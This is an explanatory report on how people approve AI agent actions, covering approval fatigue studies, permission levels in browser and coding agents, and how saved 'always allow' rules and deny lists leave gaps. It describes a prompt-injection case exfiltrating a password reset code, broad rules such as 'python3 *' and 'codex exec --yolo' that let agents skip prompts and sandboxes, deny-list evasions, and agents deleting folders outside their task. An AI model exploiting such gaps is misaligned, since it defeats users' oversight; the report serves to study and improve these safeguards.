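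Other products still ask for approval on particular sites. Claude in Chrome requires approval for every action on some websites. In the design Google published in December 2025, its Chrome agent asks before opening certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical records. Chrome compares the address with a list, so this check doesn't depend on a model's judgement. The agent also asks before using a saved password. Before making a purchase or sending a message, it tries to pause for permission or has the user take the final step, which requires a model to recognise what the agent is about to do.

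### Handing over for passwords

Vendors have found ways to keep passwords away from the model. In the retired ChatGPT agent, the user took over the remote browser and typed the password while OpenAI stopped capturing screenshots. ChatGPT's cloud browser now shows a secure form that sends the password directly to the remote browser. Before the form appears, another model checks the request and the page for signs of phishing, the use of fake pages to steal passwords. The user can also inspect the address.

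The third way is to store the password where the agent can use it without seeing it. Muse does this with passwords that users share. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can sign in through ChatGPT's password manager or 1Password. This is more convenient, but the agent no longer has to pause while the user types each password. That pause kept the agent from entering a new account unnoticed, even if nobody had designed the login page as an approval prompt.

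None of the three limits what the agent can do after signing in. ChatGPT's cloud browser stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the site's data, so a person who signs in to a utility company's site to compare prices also gives the agent access to the account for later tasks. Requiring confirmation before the agent changes a contract therefore matters more than keeping the password secret.

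A safeguard that relies on the user taking over can also fail if the interface stops working. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer sometimes couldn't take over when asked because the interface had frozen.

### What connecting an account permits

Connecting an account such as Gmail lets an assistant use it more directly than by clicking through a website. The connection also provides named actions, such as "read message" and "send message", which the product can treat differently without interpreting a page. This depends on the actions being labeled correctly, and in Michael and Roesner's test of the Claude chatbot, one label was wrong.

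For connected apps, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists up to four levels:

- "Always ask" requires approval even for reading.
- "Allow read actions" lets ChatGPT read freely but requires approval for changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions" also approves minor actions, while riskier ones may need confirmation or fail.
- "Allow all actions" removes the additional prompts for supported actions.

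Users can't make the last level the default for their whole account, though it may be available for one app or connection. OpenAI says that sending an email, changing a file and making a purchase can need extra review. An approval prompt may still include an "Always allow" button on an eligible personal account, but not for members of managed workplaces or for actions that need additional safety review. OpenAI described these levels before it launched Dots, which may have different rules.

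Users can easily confuse the access that a service such as Gmail grants to ChatGPT with ChatGPT's own permission setting, which determines when it asks before using that access. Changing the setting to "Always ask" doesn't remove the access. To do that, the user has to disconnect the account.

Read access can be dangerous even when an agent has no permission to change anything. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that checks a user's calendar and email to choose a restaurant. A malicious comment on a web page contains instructions to find a password reset code in the inbox and send it to another site. The agent needs to read the inbox for its task, but the harm arises because it can also send information out, which in a browser only requires typing into a form.

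Meta's agent, Muse, runs on the same remote machine as a separate agent called Sentinel, which must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Sentinel can allow an action, block it or ask the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. For example, a person could let Muse use an airline account only for this week's trip.

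Proactive agents such as Dots make it harder to tell what the user has authorised. Dots look for ways to help by reading connected apps with read-only tools. In one example Reynar quotes from OpenAI, a tester's Dot noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it, and sent it after the tester approved. Nobody had asked for the invoice, so the tester had to judge whether to send it at all, as well as whether the amount was right. A model that reviews actions by comparing them with the user's request would have had little basis for reviewing this one.

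At work, the person who sets an agent's approval rules may not be the person using it. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, the company's workplace agents require human approval by default for actions that write to other systems, but whoever builds an agent can change this. In group chats with xAI's Grok Bot, only the person whose message the bot is answering can approve an action, and the approval prompt doesn't offer "Always allow".

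### Differences from coding agents

Programmers chose to use a tool that runs commands, and many can read those commands. Meta built Muse for people with no technical experience, but some prompts don't require it. Almost anyone can judge "buy these shoes for £60", while plenty of programmers would struggle with a long shell command. Ordinary users have more difficulty with decisions about access, such as whether a sign-in page is genuine or what a permission to "manage" an account includes.

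Users of assistants also lack version control. A programmer can go back to an earlier commit, but an inbox has no earlier version to restore after an agent sends twenty replies. For purchases, Meta's Muse uses Stripe's payment service Link, which covers lost or damaged items and gives no-fee returns on eligible orders. A return takes days and depends on the item, so it is a much weaker remedy than restoring an earlier version of a file.

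Isolation limits accidental access to accounts and data. ChatGPT's cloud browser keeps its own cookies and can't use the accounts open in the user's personal browser. Muse's separate machine keeps one person's data away from another person's agent. But neither can limit the effects of an email once it has been sent. Confining an assistant as tightly as a coding agent with no network access would prevent it from doing most errands.

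Websites can restrict agents regardless of the user's permission settings. Some block automated browsers, and Axios reports that the restaurant booking service Resy has made clear it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. A user could therefore approve every step of a booking and still lose their account. The user's approval also doesn't determine whether a restaurant or shop accepts an order, or who is liable if the order is wrong.

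### What is known about how users change these settings

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta do not appear to have published figures on how users of these products change their settings, such as how many turn off approvals in Claude in Chrome, select "Always allow" in ChatGPT or give Muse permission to send email. Meta executives told Axios that they worried about people approving requests reflexively, which is why Muse lets previously authorised, lower-risk tasks proceed. Their concern is not evidence of how users actually behave. Figures from coding agents are a poor substitute, because a programmer who stops approving file edits is taking a different risk from someone who lets an assistant answer their email.

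## How carefully people read approval prompts

Claude Code users approve nearly every permission prompt they see. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that they accepted 93% of prompts as of March. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. Users rejected 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests.

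Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. It doesn't give the number of prompts behind either figure or explain why the rate rose. The rise may be due to a change in who answers prompts, because users who move to bypass mode or auto mode stop seeing most prompts. Both figures date from before August 14, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default.

### Why a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness

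Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 970 of them are fine. Someone who reads every request and judges each one perfectly will approve 97%, while someone who always clicks "yes" without reading will approve 100%. If only five requests are bad, the perfect reader will approve 99.5%, and it becomes almost impossible to tell the two people apart by approval rate.

The approval rate depends on three quantities:

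approval rate = (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) + *b*(1 − *c*)

The approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully a user reviews requests, because it depends on the share of requests that are bad as well as the shares of bad requests the user catches and good requests the user refuses by mistake. If 3% of requests are bad, a user who reviews them perfectly approves 97%. If only 0.5% are bad, a user who catches none of them and mistakenly refuses 3% of the good ones also approves about 97%.

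Bad requests seem to be rare. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's reviewing model approved 99.1% of real requests from its own staff to let Codex act outside its sandbox. Anthropic found that its reviewing model blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions. Neither figure gives the true share of bad requests, since the models miss some, and OpenAI measured its model on requests that users had already approved. Still, if other people's agents behave similarly, a careful user might well approve more than 97% of requests. Users also refuse commands that are harmless but unhelpful, which lowers the approval rate.

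The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users will reject a request when they see a reason to. However, a user may reject a harmless plan because it picks the wrong design or does too much. Unsatisfactory plans are probably far more common than dangerous commands, so even a perfectly attentive user would reject plans more often than commands. Measuring attention requires a request that the researchers already know the user should refuse.

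### A dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic ran such a test before changing the default. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring.

Partway through each session, Anthropic changed one approval prompt to show a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also had auto mode's reviewing model judge the same commands.

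The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the model blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the model blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people blocked six that the model allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
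| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught only six of the 116 commands that the model missed, or about 5%. If every command had needed approval from both the model and a person, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the model alone. Adding these testers as a second check would therefore have made almost no difference, although people who saw far fewer prompts might have paid more attention to each.

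Testers also did worse as a session went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's block rate stayed flat.

That drop looks like approval fatigue, but it could also come from differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the command's position. If it didn't, the testers who saw the command after 50 prompts may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start.

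Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Some may have brought habits from their own work, and others may not have understood the command or cared what happened to a test environment.

### How far to trust the result

Anthropic commissioned the study, sells the model that did better, and published the result in the article announcing that model as the default. The article doesn't list the dangerous commands, so readers can't check how obvious they were. There is also some doubt about whether the participants were developers, who should be better at recognising a dangerous command. They are described as professional testers in the article's text, but as paid developers in its chart, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

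The paid testers weren't working in their own code, so they had less reason to read `rm -rf` closely than a developer who could lose a week's work. Knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful, or made them hurry to finish the coding task they thought counted.

Each session had one planted command, and the published result measures only whether reviewers caught it, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the model refused harmless commands in these sessions, although the 0.4% figure from its earlier test suggests that the model wasn't blocking everything.

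Using clearly dangerous commands may also have helped the model. Harder cases depend on what the user meant. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests auto mode on 128 prompts where the user's aim is clear but the target or the risk isn't. In Anthropic's own earlier test on 52 real overeager actions, the model let 17% through. The company wrote then that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

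13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own projects. The gap between people and the model is harder to dismiss, because developers would have to catch more than six times as many of these commands as the testers did to match the model.

Anthropic's evidence from real projects supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. The company looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

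### When people expect bad requests

People catch much more when they are looking for threats. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a timed browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands. Players knew to look for threats, which made up about 34% of the commands. Across more than 40,000 runs, the average player caught about two-thirds of the threats.

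Players' success depended heavily on how a threat looked. They missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as `rm -rf /`, but 35% of commands that reached outside the task, such as one that opens a file of cloud login keys. They did worst on `npm run analyze`, which they approved 64.7% of the time even though the agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that the script would send data to an outside server. The `npm test` prompt in the earlier worked example has the same weakness.

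Players' vigilance also led them to refuse harmless commands. They blocked `rm -rf dist/`, a routine way to clear old build files, 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people from outside the software industry. One group of 34 approved or refused each of 18 actions in an assistant's simulated day. The prompts described each action in plain language and included any recipient or amount of money. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, and participants refused these 59.6% of the time.

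Some of the approvals in Yan's study were probably sensible, since an action can go beyond the request without being dangerous. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling.

| Test | People | How common bad requests were | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
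| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| scalex.dev | Players of an online game | About 34% of commands | About 66% |
| Yan | 34 people from outside the software industry | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |

The three tests differ in too many ways to show that the rarity of bad requests caused the low score in Anthropic's study. But bad requests are also rare in ordinary work, and users get no warning of them, so Anthropic's test is the most realistic of the three in these respects.

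Yan also found that people who want to be asked aren't necessarily strict about what they approve. A second group of 35 people first set a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When they were then asked about actions that went beyond the task, they approved 133 of 199, or 67%, while the group that had to decide on every action approved 40%. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, because Yan recruited part of the second group separately and its members saw only the actions their own rules sent them.

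### What developers say they do

Developers describe themselves as more careful than Anthropic's testers were. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some gave more than one answer, so the same person may read some requests closely and skim others.

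A third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, because the figure is self-reported. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests all seemed similar. Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster, and a third said they approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

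People check approval requests more carefully when they seem risky or out of place. In the survey, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Almost a third (30.8%) said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. One interviewee asks the agent to explain every deletion, and once saw an agent request permission to delete the computer's whole C drive.

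Skimming until something stands out is a reasonable way to handle dozens of prompts, and someone skimming would probably catch a request to delete the C drive. It fails when a harmful command looks routine, as `npm run analyze` did in the game. It also fails when people miss commands they expect to catch, and Anthropic's testers mostly approved commands that its researchers considered clearly dangerous.

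Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September about how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. Sixty-four percent said they often did so for at least one kind. The share for individual kinds ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools. Among developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

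More surprisingly, developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear about more incidents and approve more loosely. The researchers suggest that some developers may have shifted their attention from the prompts to the agent's work, since 57% said they watch its output and step in when needed.

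Wu and colleagues don't treat every quick approval as a mistake. A developer who has seen the same safe command many times risks little by approving it at a glance. Their survey can't separate those approvals from dangerous ones. Both their survey and the one by Salerno and colleagues relied on volunteers.

### Prompts that are hard to judge

Some users read a prompt and still can't tell what the command will do. Wang and colleagues found that most approval prompts in the products they studied show the raw command on a single line, which gives the user very little to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of problems with agents, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt told the user too little. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the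 script does.

Reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't fix this problem, because the user would have to open the file to find out. Trębacz and colleagues likewise name both fatigue and lack of expertise as reasons people approve commands they don't fully understand.

According to *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic launched Claude Code with approval prompts for edits, commands and network access because most users were developers who could read a shell command. Approval fatigue appeared within weeks. Anthropic decided that it shouldn't expect users of Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, to judge such commands, and confined that agent to a virtual machine.

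### Habituation to security warnings

Security researchers observed habituation, a weakening response to something repeated, with computer warnings long before coding agents existed. In one experiment described in *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, people spent about 15 seconds on a message at first and about two seconds after three exposures. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed people for three weeks as they installed phone apps. Participants heeded permission warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings kept changing in appearance.

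In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to measure attention to warnings over a five-day working week. Attention recovered somewhat between days but still fell sharply across the week. A developer who starts a new session each morning may therefore not regain full attention to approval prompts.

*The Fog of Warnings*, by Vance, Eargle and colleagues, addresses how habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another that resembles it. Approval prompts seem especially prone to this because the dialogs for harmless and risky commands look alike. Each routine approval may make the user slightly less likely to read a later prompt for a risky command.

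Falling scrutiny could reflect trust rather than habituation, since someone who has approved fifty harmless commands has some evidence that the next will be harmless too. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tries to separate the two explanations by examining how people review code changes submitted by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably, 65% became more approving and 35% less. Their comments also pointed more to habituation than to well-founded trust alone. However, these reviewers were judging finished code, which gave them more to look at than a one-line command.

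Better prompts might help people pay attention to and understand what they are approving. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspect diffs (line-by-line displays of an agent's code changes) less often waved through several kinds of risky action, including destructive commands and access to passwords. Wu and colleagues suggest that prompts could preview which files an action will touch and what it will change. They leave open whether such previews would improve people's decisions or only increase their confidence in them.

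## How saved "always allow" rules accumulate

Users who tire of approval prompts can stop some of them by choosing "always allow" or "don't ask again". The saved rule may cover far more than the action the user approved, and it often stays in effect until someone removes it.

### What "always allow" saves

In VS Code, users can choose how much a rule covers and how long it lasts. Microsoft lists these options for Copilot sessions with manual permissions:

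| Prompt | What the user can allow | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Run a command | The exact command, or a prefix (its opening words) such as `npm run build` | Commands that start differently |
| Fetch a web page | The site shown in the prompt | The site's subdomains and its unencrypted version |
| Read a file | That file or, sometimes, a folder | Editing |
| Edit a file | That file or, sometimes, a folder | Reading |

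"Allow Once" is the default answer. Users can also allow the action for the rest of the session or choose "Always Allow", which still applies after a restart.

If the file belongs to a git project, the folder option creates a rule that covers the whole project, not just the folder. Someone who uses it to approve a typo fix in a help page also approves edits to the project's build scripts.

Users can also approve whole tools. In VS Code's screen for managing approvals, they can trust every tool from an extension or outside server with one checkbox. They can also choose separately to have a tool's results added to the conversation without review, which is risky if the results might contain a prompt injection.

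How far a saved rule reaches depends on where the product stores it. If a user in Claude Code chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, the rule applies to every future session in the same git project, but approval to edit files lasts only until the session ends. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex saves command rules in the user's home folder, so a rule saved during a weekend experiment also applies to work projects on the same computer. VS Code saves permanently approved commands in user-level settings, which also apply across projects.

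Products also suggest the wording of rules. For `npm test`, Claude Code offers to save `npm test *`. The asterisk stands for any text, so the rule allows the tests to run with any options. Codex may also propose a prefix, and OpenAI tells users to check it carefully before accepting.

One click can save several rules. When the agent joins commands into one line, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval, up to five. Each rule works independently, even if the user only meant to approve that combination.

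Anthropic's Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. However, Anthropic explains that Claude Code keeps personal rules in a file that it leaves out of commits. Colleagues who review the project's code therefore won't normally see these rules.

### Why allowing Python allows nearly everything

Suppose the agent asks to run `python3 report.py`, a harmless script that the user has read, and the user saves the rule `python3 *`. Claude Code then compares the text of each later command with the rule, so any single command that starts with `python3` matches, whatever the program does.

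A Python program can delete files, read saved passwords, contact a server or start another command. The agent can write a program to a file and run it, or include the program in the command itself. If the user has saved an "always allow" rule for Python, a short Python program can delete a folder called `old_data` without triggering a prompt, even though the command `rm -rf old_data` would still trigger one in manual mode.

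A deny rule for `rm` wouldn't help either. Anthropic explains that deny rules apply to the command text and to file commands that Claude Code recognises, but not to files that a Python script opens itself. In Claude Code, a sandbox or the restrictions on the user's own account could still limit the damage. In Codex, the allow rule also removes the sandbox for these commands.

An agent can avoid the prompt without meaning to. Programmers often write a short script to rename or delete many files, and an agent may do the same because it is the easiest way to finish the task. The user then gets no chance to notice if the script matches too many files.

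Other programs create the same problem. `node` runs JavaScript, which can do much the same things as Python. Devbox, a tool that runs commands in a prepared environment, accepts almost any command after `devbox run`. Anthropic warns that the rule `devbox run *` would therefore also match the deletion command `devbox run rm -rf .`.

The position of the asterisk matters too. The rule `git log *` allows only commands that display a project's history. The rule `git * main` matches any git command that ends in "main", including one with an option that makes git start another program, so it doesn't limit the agent to the project's main branch as it appears to.

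People who build coding agents also save broad rules. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of users in OpenAI's internal traffic allowed every command starting with `python`, though they don't give a number. They also found a settings file that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`. With that rule, an agent could start a second copy of Codex with no approval prompts and no sandbox. OpenAI's staff presumably know what Python can do, so a lack of technical knowledge probably isn't the main reason people save such rules.

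### How narrow rules add up

Several narrow rules can together give an agent broad access, even if each one seems reasonable. In the earlier example, `npm test` ran whatever code the agent had put in the tests. A user who permanently allows that command and also allows file edits for the session has therefore allowed nearly as much as the Python rule does.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with an office assistant. A user asks the assistant to answer a customer's product question. The assistant emails a brochure and searches the sales folder for prices, and the user gives it standing permission to use the email and search tools. Later, the assistant searches the user's whole home folder, compresses a sensitive file and emails it to someone outside the company. The permissions cover each tool as a whole, so they don't limit which folders the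 assistant searches or what it attaches.

A saved rule can also loosen a different safeguard. Anthropic notes that when a Claude Code user permanently allows the agent to fetch pages from a website, the rule also lets sandboxed commands contact that site. The user may have only wanted the agent to read documentation there, but commands can now send data to the site too.

Each new rule can combine with any of the earlier ones. Five rules make 10 pairs, and 20 rules make 190. Most pairs are harmless, but the prompt for the twentieth rule shows only the requested action, so the user would have to remember the other 19 rules to judge what the new one adds.

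### How many users have broad rules

Anthropic published figures on the settings of active Claude Code users in the terminal as of June 2026:

- 49.5% had manually created an allow rule for Bash, the tool that runs shell commands.
- 5% allowed any shell command.
- Another 43% had rules for programs such as Python or Node, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent to allowing any command.
- 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a Bash command.

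It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% refer to all active users or only to those who had created a rule. If they refer to all active users, about 97% of people with a manually created rule had one that allowed nearly anything. If they refer only to people who had created a rule, about 24% of all active users had one that broad.

The 62% includes both people who clicked "don't ask again" for a command such as `npm test` and people who turned off all approvals, which is a much bigger step.

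Anthropic also reports that the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks, but doesn't make clear which share it means. Saved rules stay in place, so the share of users who have one can rise even if people don't save new rules more often. Growth therefore doesn't necessarily mean that users were becoming less careful.

These figures count people and don't show how many rules a typical user has, how often the agent relies on them, or how many of these users work inside a container, where a broad rule does less harm. Anthropic published them to support making auto mode the default, and that mode suspends many of the same broad rules. The figures still show that many users nominally in manual mode had stopped reviewing a large part of what the agent could do.

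### Saving a boundary instead of a tool

If users save broad rules because narrow ones don't stop enough prompts, offering them better options might help. Li and colleagues built ConLeash to do this. It checks an agent's requests to outside tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to services such as email.

ConLeash describes each request by where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is, and what the action does. It can also record a specific resource, such as a folder. A new request runs without a prompt only if it is no broader than an earlier approval in any respect. If the user allowed reading within `/project/sales/`, a search there runs immediately, while a search of `/home/` triggers a new prompt.

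The prompt offers several scopes, such as one file or its parent folder. Users can also write a ban in plain English, such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients". ConLeash turns this into a rule that no later approval can override. It tracks sensitive data from one step to the next, so compressing a file before emailing it wouldn't get around the ban.

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash with 16 people, most of whom used AI agents daily. Each person completed some tasks with ConLeash and others with standard prompts that offered "Allow", "Deny" or "Always Allow" for the whole tool. They chose "Always Allow" in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the standard prompts. ConLeash approved 41.9% of tool calls by reusing an earlier approval, and 15 of the 16 people preferred it.

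The increase in permanent approvals is less worrying here than it would normally be, because each one had a boundary and the user got another prompt if the agent tried to cross it. However, the 46.3% shows only that people liked the option, not that they refused more harmful actions when the new prompt appeared. Before the test, 13 of the 16 said they used "Always Allow" to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully.

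Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers at two companies. They counted 291 requests that went beyond what the user had approved earlier. ConLeash caught 278 of them, or 95.5%, while permission for a whole tool caught none, because the product never asks about that tool again once permission is given. The researchers identified these crossings using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, which gave their system an advantage, and many of the crossings may have been harmless.

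In one of the more worrying cases, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another. In the replay, Claude Code's auto mode allowed the deletion. Li and colleagues explain that auto mode judges whether an action is risky in itself and doesn't check whether it falls within the scope of earlier approvals.

ConLeash uses a language model to work out the four properties, which takes 4.69 seconds per request, although saving results for reuse could reduce the delay. If the model describes a request wrongly, ConLeash may ask unnecessarily or miss a crossing. ConLeash failed to turn 3 of the participants' 48 bans into rules because they were too vague (one was "don't touch my photos"). It also can't express a time limit such as "allow for today".

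### When users write the rules in advance

Users could also set their rules before the agent starts, when no prompt is holding up the work. Yan tested this in the simulated day described earlier, in which 7 of an assistant's 18 actions went beyond its task. The full study compared 113 people in three groups. The first group decided on every action individually. In the second, a model approved some actions and sent the rest to the user. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

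| Group | People | Actions beyond the task that were blocked | Prompts per person | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model approves some actions | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules blocked the fewest actions beyond the task. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap with the model group was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The model in that group sent all seven actions beyond the task to the user, so the result reflects people's decisions, not how well a model blocks actions by itself.

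The rules worked fairly well when they applied without a prompt. "Never" rules blocked 31 actions that went beyond the task, and "allow" rules let 15 through. But participants chose "ask" for most of their rules, and then approved another 133 of these actions when prompted. Some had changed their minds. In 24 of the 56 cases where a participant had earlier said the assistant should never take a particular action, they later approved it.

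For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked both unwanted actions without stopping anything the task required, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. In other categories, a firm rule had a drawback because the same category included both useful and unwanted actions. "Never" rules blocked 11 actions that the assistant needed to take.

Yan's study doesn't show why people approved more after choosing "ask". The groups also differed in ways other than who wrote the rules. Without the participants recruited later, the gap with the group that approved everything was slightly larger, at 25.0 points. Nobody's real money or messages were at risk. The exercise took about 11 minutes, so it can't show whether people would improve their rules over weeks of use.

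The participants chose "allow" for only 10 of their 140 rules, while broad allow rules are common among Claude Code users. The two groups do different work, but timing may explain part of the difference. Someone planning ahead has little reason to give blanket permission, but a developer who keeps getting interrupted by prompts can stop them with one click.

### Removing and suspending old rules

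An expiry date would stop rules from accumulating, but VS Code's prompts offer no option between approval for one session and permanent approval. Claude Code's sample prompt for a shell command lets the user approve once, save a permanent rule, or switch to auto mode. Meta's Muse lets users limit a permission to a set period.

Claude Code and VS Code both let users review saved rules. In Claude Code, `/permissions` shows each rule and the file it comes from. If the user removes a rule while the agent is working, the change applies from the next tool call. Codex has a command that tests how its rules would apply to a particular command. These tools help people who already suspect a problem. Someone who sees `python3 *` in a list still has to know why it is dangerous, and a test covers only the commands the user thinks to try.

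VS Code's reset command spares users from judging each rule, but it also brings back all the prompts for harmless commands, so users may soon save the same broad rules again. Yan suggests products could look for patterns in a user's approvals and propose narrower rules. For example, after a user approves several messages to the same person, the product could offer to allow messages to that person while still asking about new recipients.

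Claude Code's auto mode suspends the broadest rules, so commands that relied on them go to the reviewing model. Anthropic notes that Claude Code restores these rules when the user leaves auto mode. Someone who switches to manual mode to be more careful can therefore end up with less supervision of some commands than they had in auto mode. If they once saved `python3 *`, for example, Python commands will run with no prompt and no reviewing model.

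Claude Code also has to recognise which rules are broad. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) found that the list it uses for this left out a common text-processing program that can also start shell commands. An allow rule for that program could let other commands skip the reviewing model. They reported the gap to Anthropic, which was still considering the report when they wrote the paper.

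### Why lists of forbidden commands have gaps

Users can limit an overly broad allow rule by adding deny rules for the commands they fear most, since deny rules take priority in both Claude Code and Codex. This works only if the user can think of every command that would do the same damage.

Chen and Lin tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands published on GitHub for the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. They had a language model suggest other commands that might do what each list was meant to prevent, then ran those commands in a sandbox to check. The tests covered seven file operations, such as reading, copying and deleting.

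Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists meant to block it missed at least one command that could do the same thing. Lists from popular projects were sometimes better, but for any given operation, at least 44.4% of them still missed at least one.

People tended to leave less familiar commands and those with several uses off their block lists. Blocking a command that has several uses can also stop useful work, so users may have left some of these out deliberately. To block every command that could read a file on a standard Linux system, they would have needed to add an average of 217 more commands to their lists.

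Chen and Lin had to use the commands already on each list to infer what its author wanted to prevent. This inference may overstate the problem in some cases. A developer might forbid one way of reading a settings file because it prints too much text, even if they don't mind the agent reading the file.

In manual mode, a command that a deny list misses will normally still trigger an approval prompt, though users approve nearly all of those prompts. The gap in the deny list matters most when an allow rule already covers the command or the user has turned prompts off.

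Both vendors warn against relying on these rules for protection. Anthropic says a deny rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes, and Microsoft calls automatic command approval "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". A deny rule for `git push` can still stop an agent from mistakenly pushing with the usual command. To prevent every push, the user has to limit what the agent's commands can reach, for instance by blocking access to the server.

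## How users move to higher autonomy with experience

An allow rule stops some approval prompts, and bypass mode stops nearly all of them. Experienced Claude Code users let sessions run without manual approval about twice as often as newer users, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The study compares people with different amounts of experience, so the gap could exist even if no user changed their habits.

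### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

Anthropic published the study in February 2026, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. The study grouped sessions by how many the user had already run and counted those with "full auto-approve", in which Claude works without manual approval. It also measured turns, which begin when Claude starts working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

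| Measure | From | To | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% | Over 40% | Users with fewer than 50 sessions and users with 750 |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% | Users with around 10 sessions and more experienced users |
| Length of the longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Under 25 minutes | Over 45 minutes | October 2025 and January 2026 |
| Length of the median turn | About 45 seconds | About 45 seconds | The same months |

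The growth in turn length at the 99.9th percentile reflects only the longest one in a thousand Claude Code turns. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that newcomers may have changed the mix of users, since the number of users doubled by mid-February, and that people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower work tasks.

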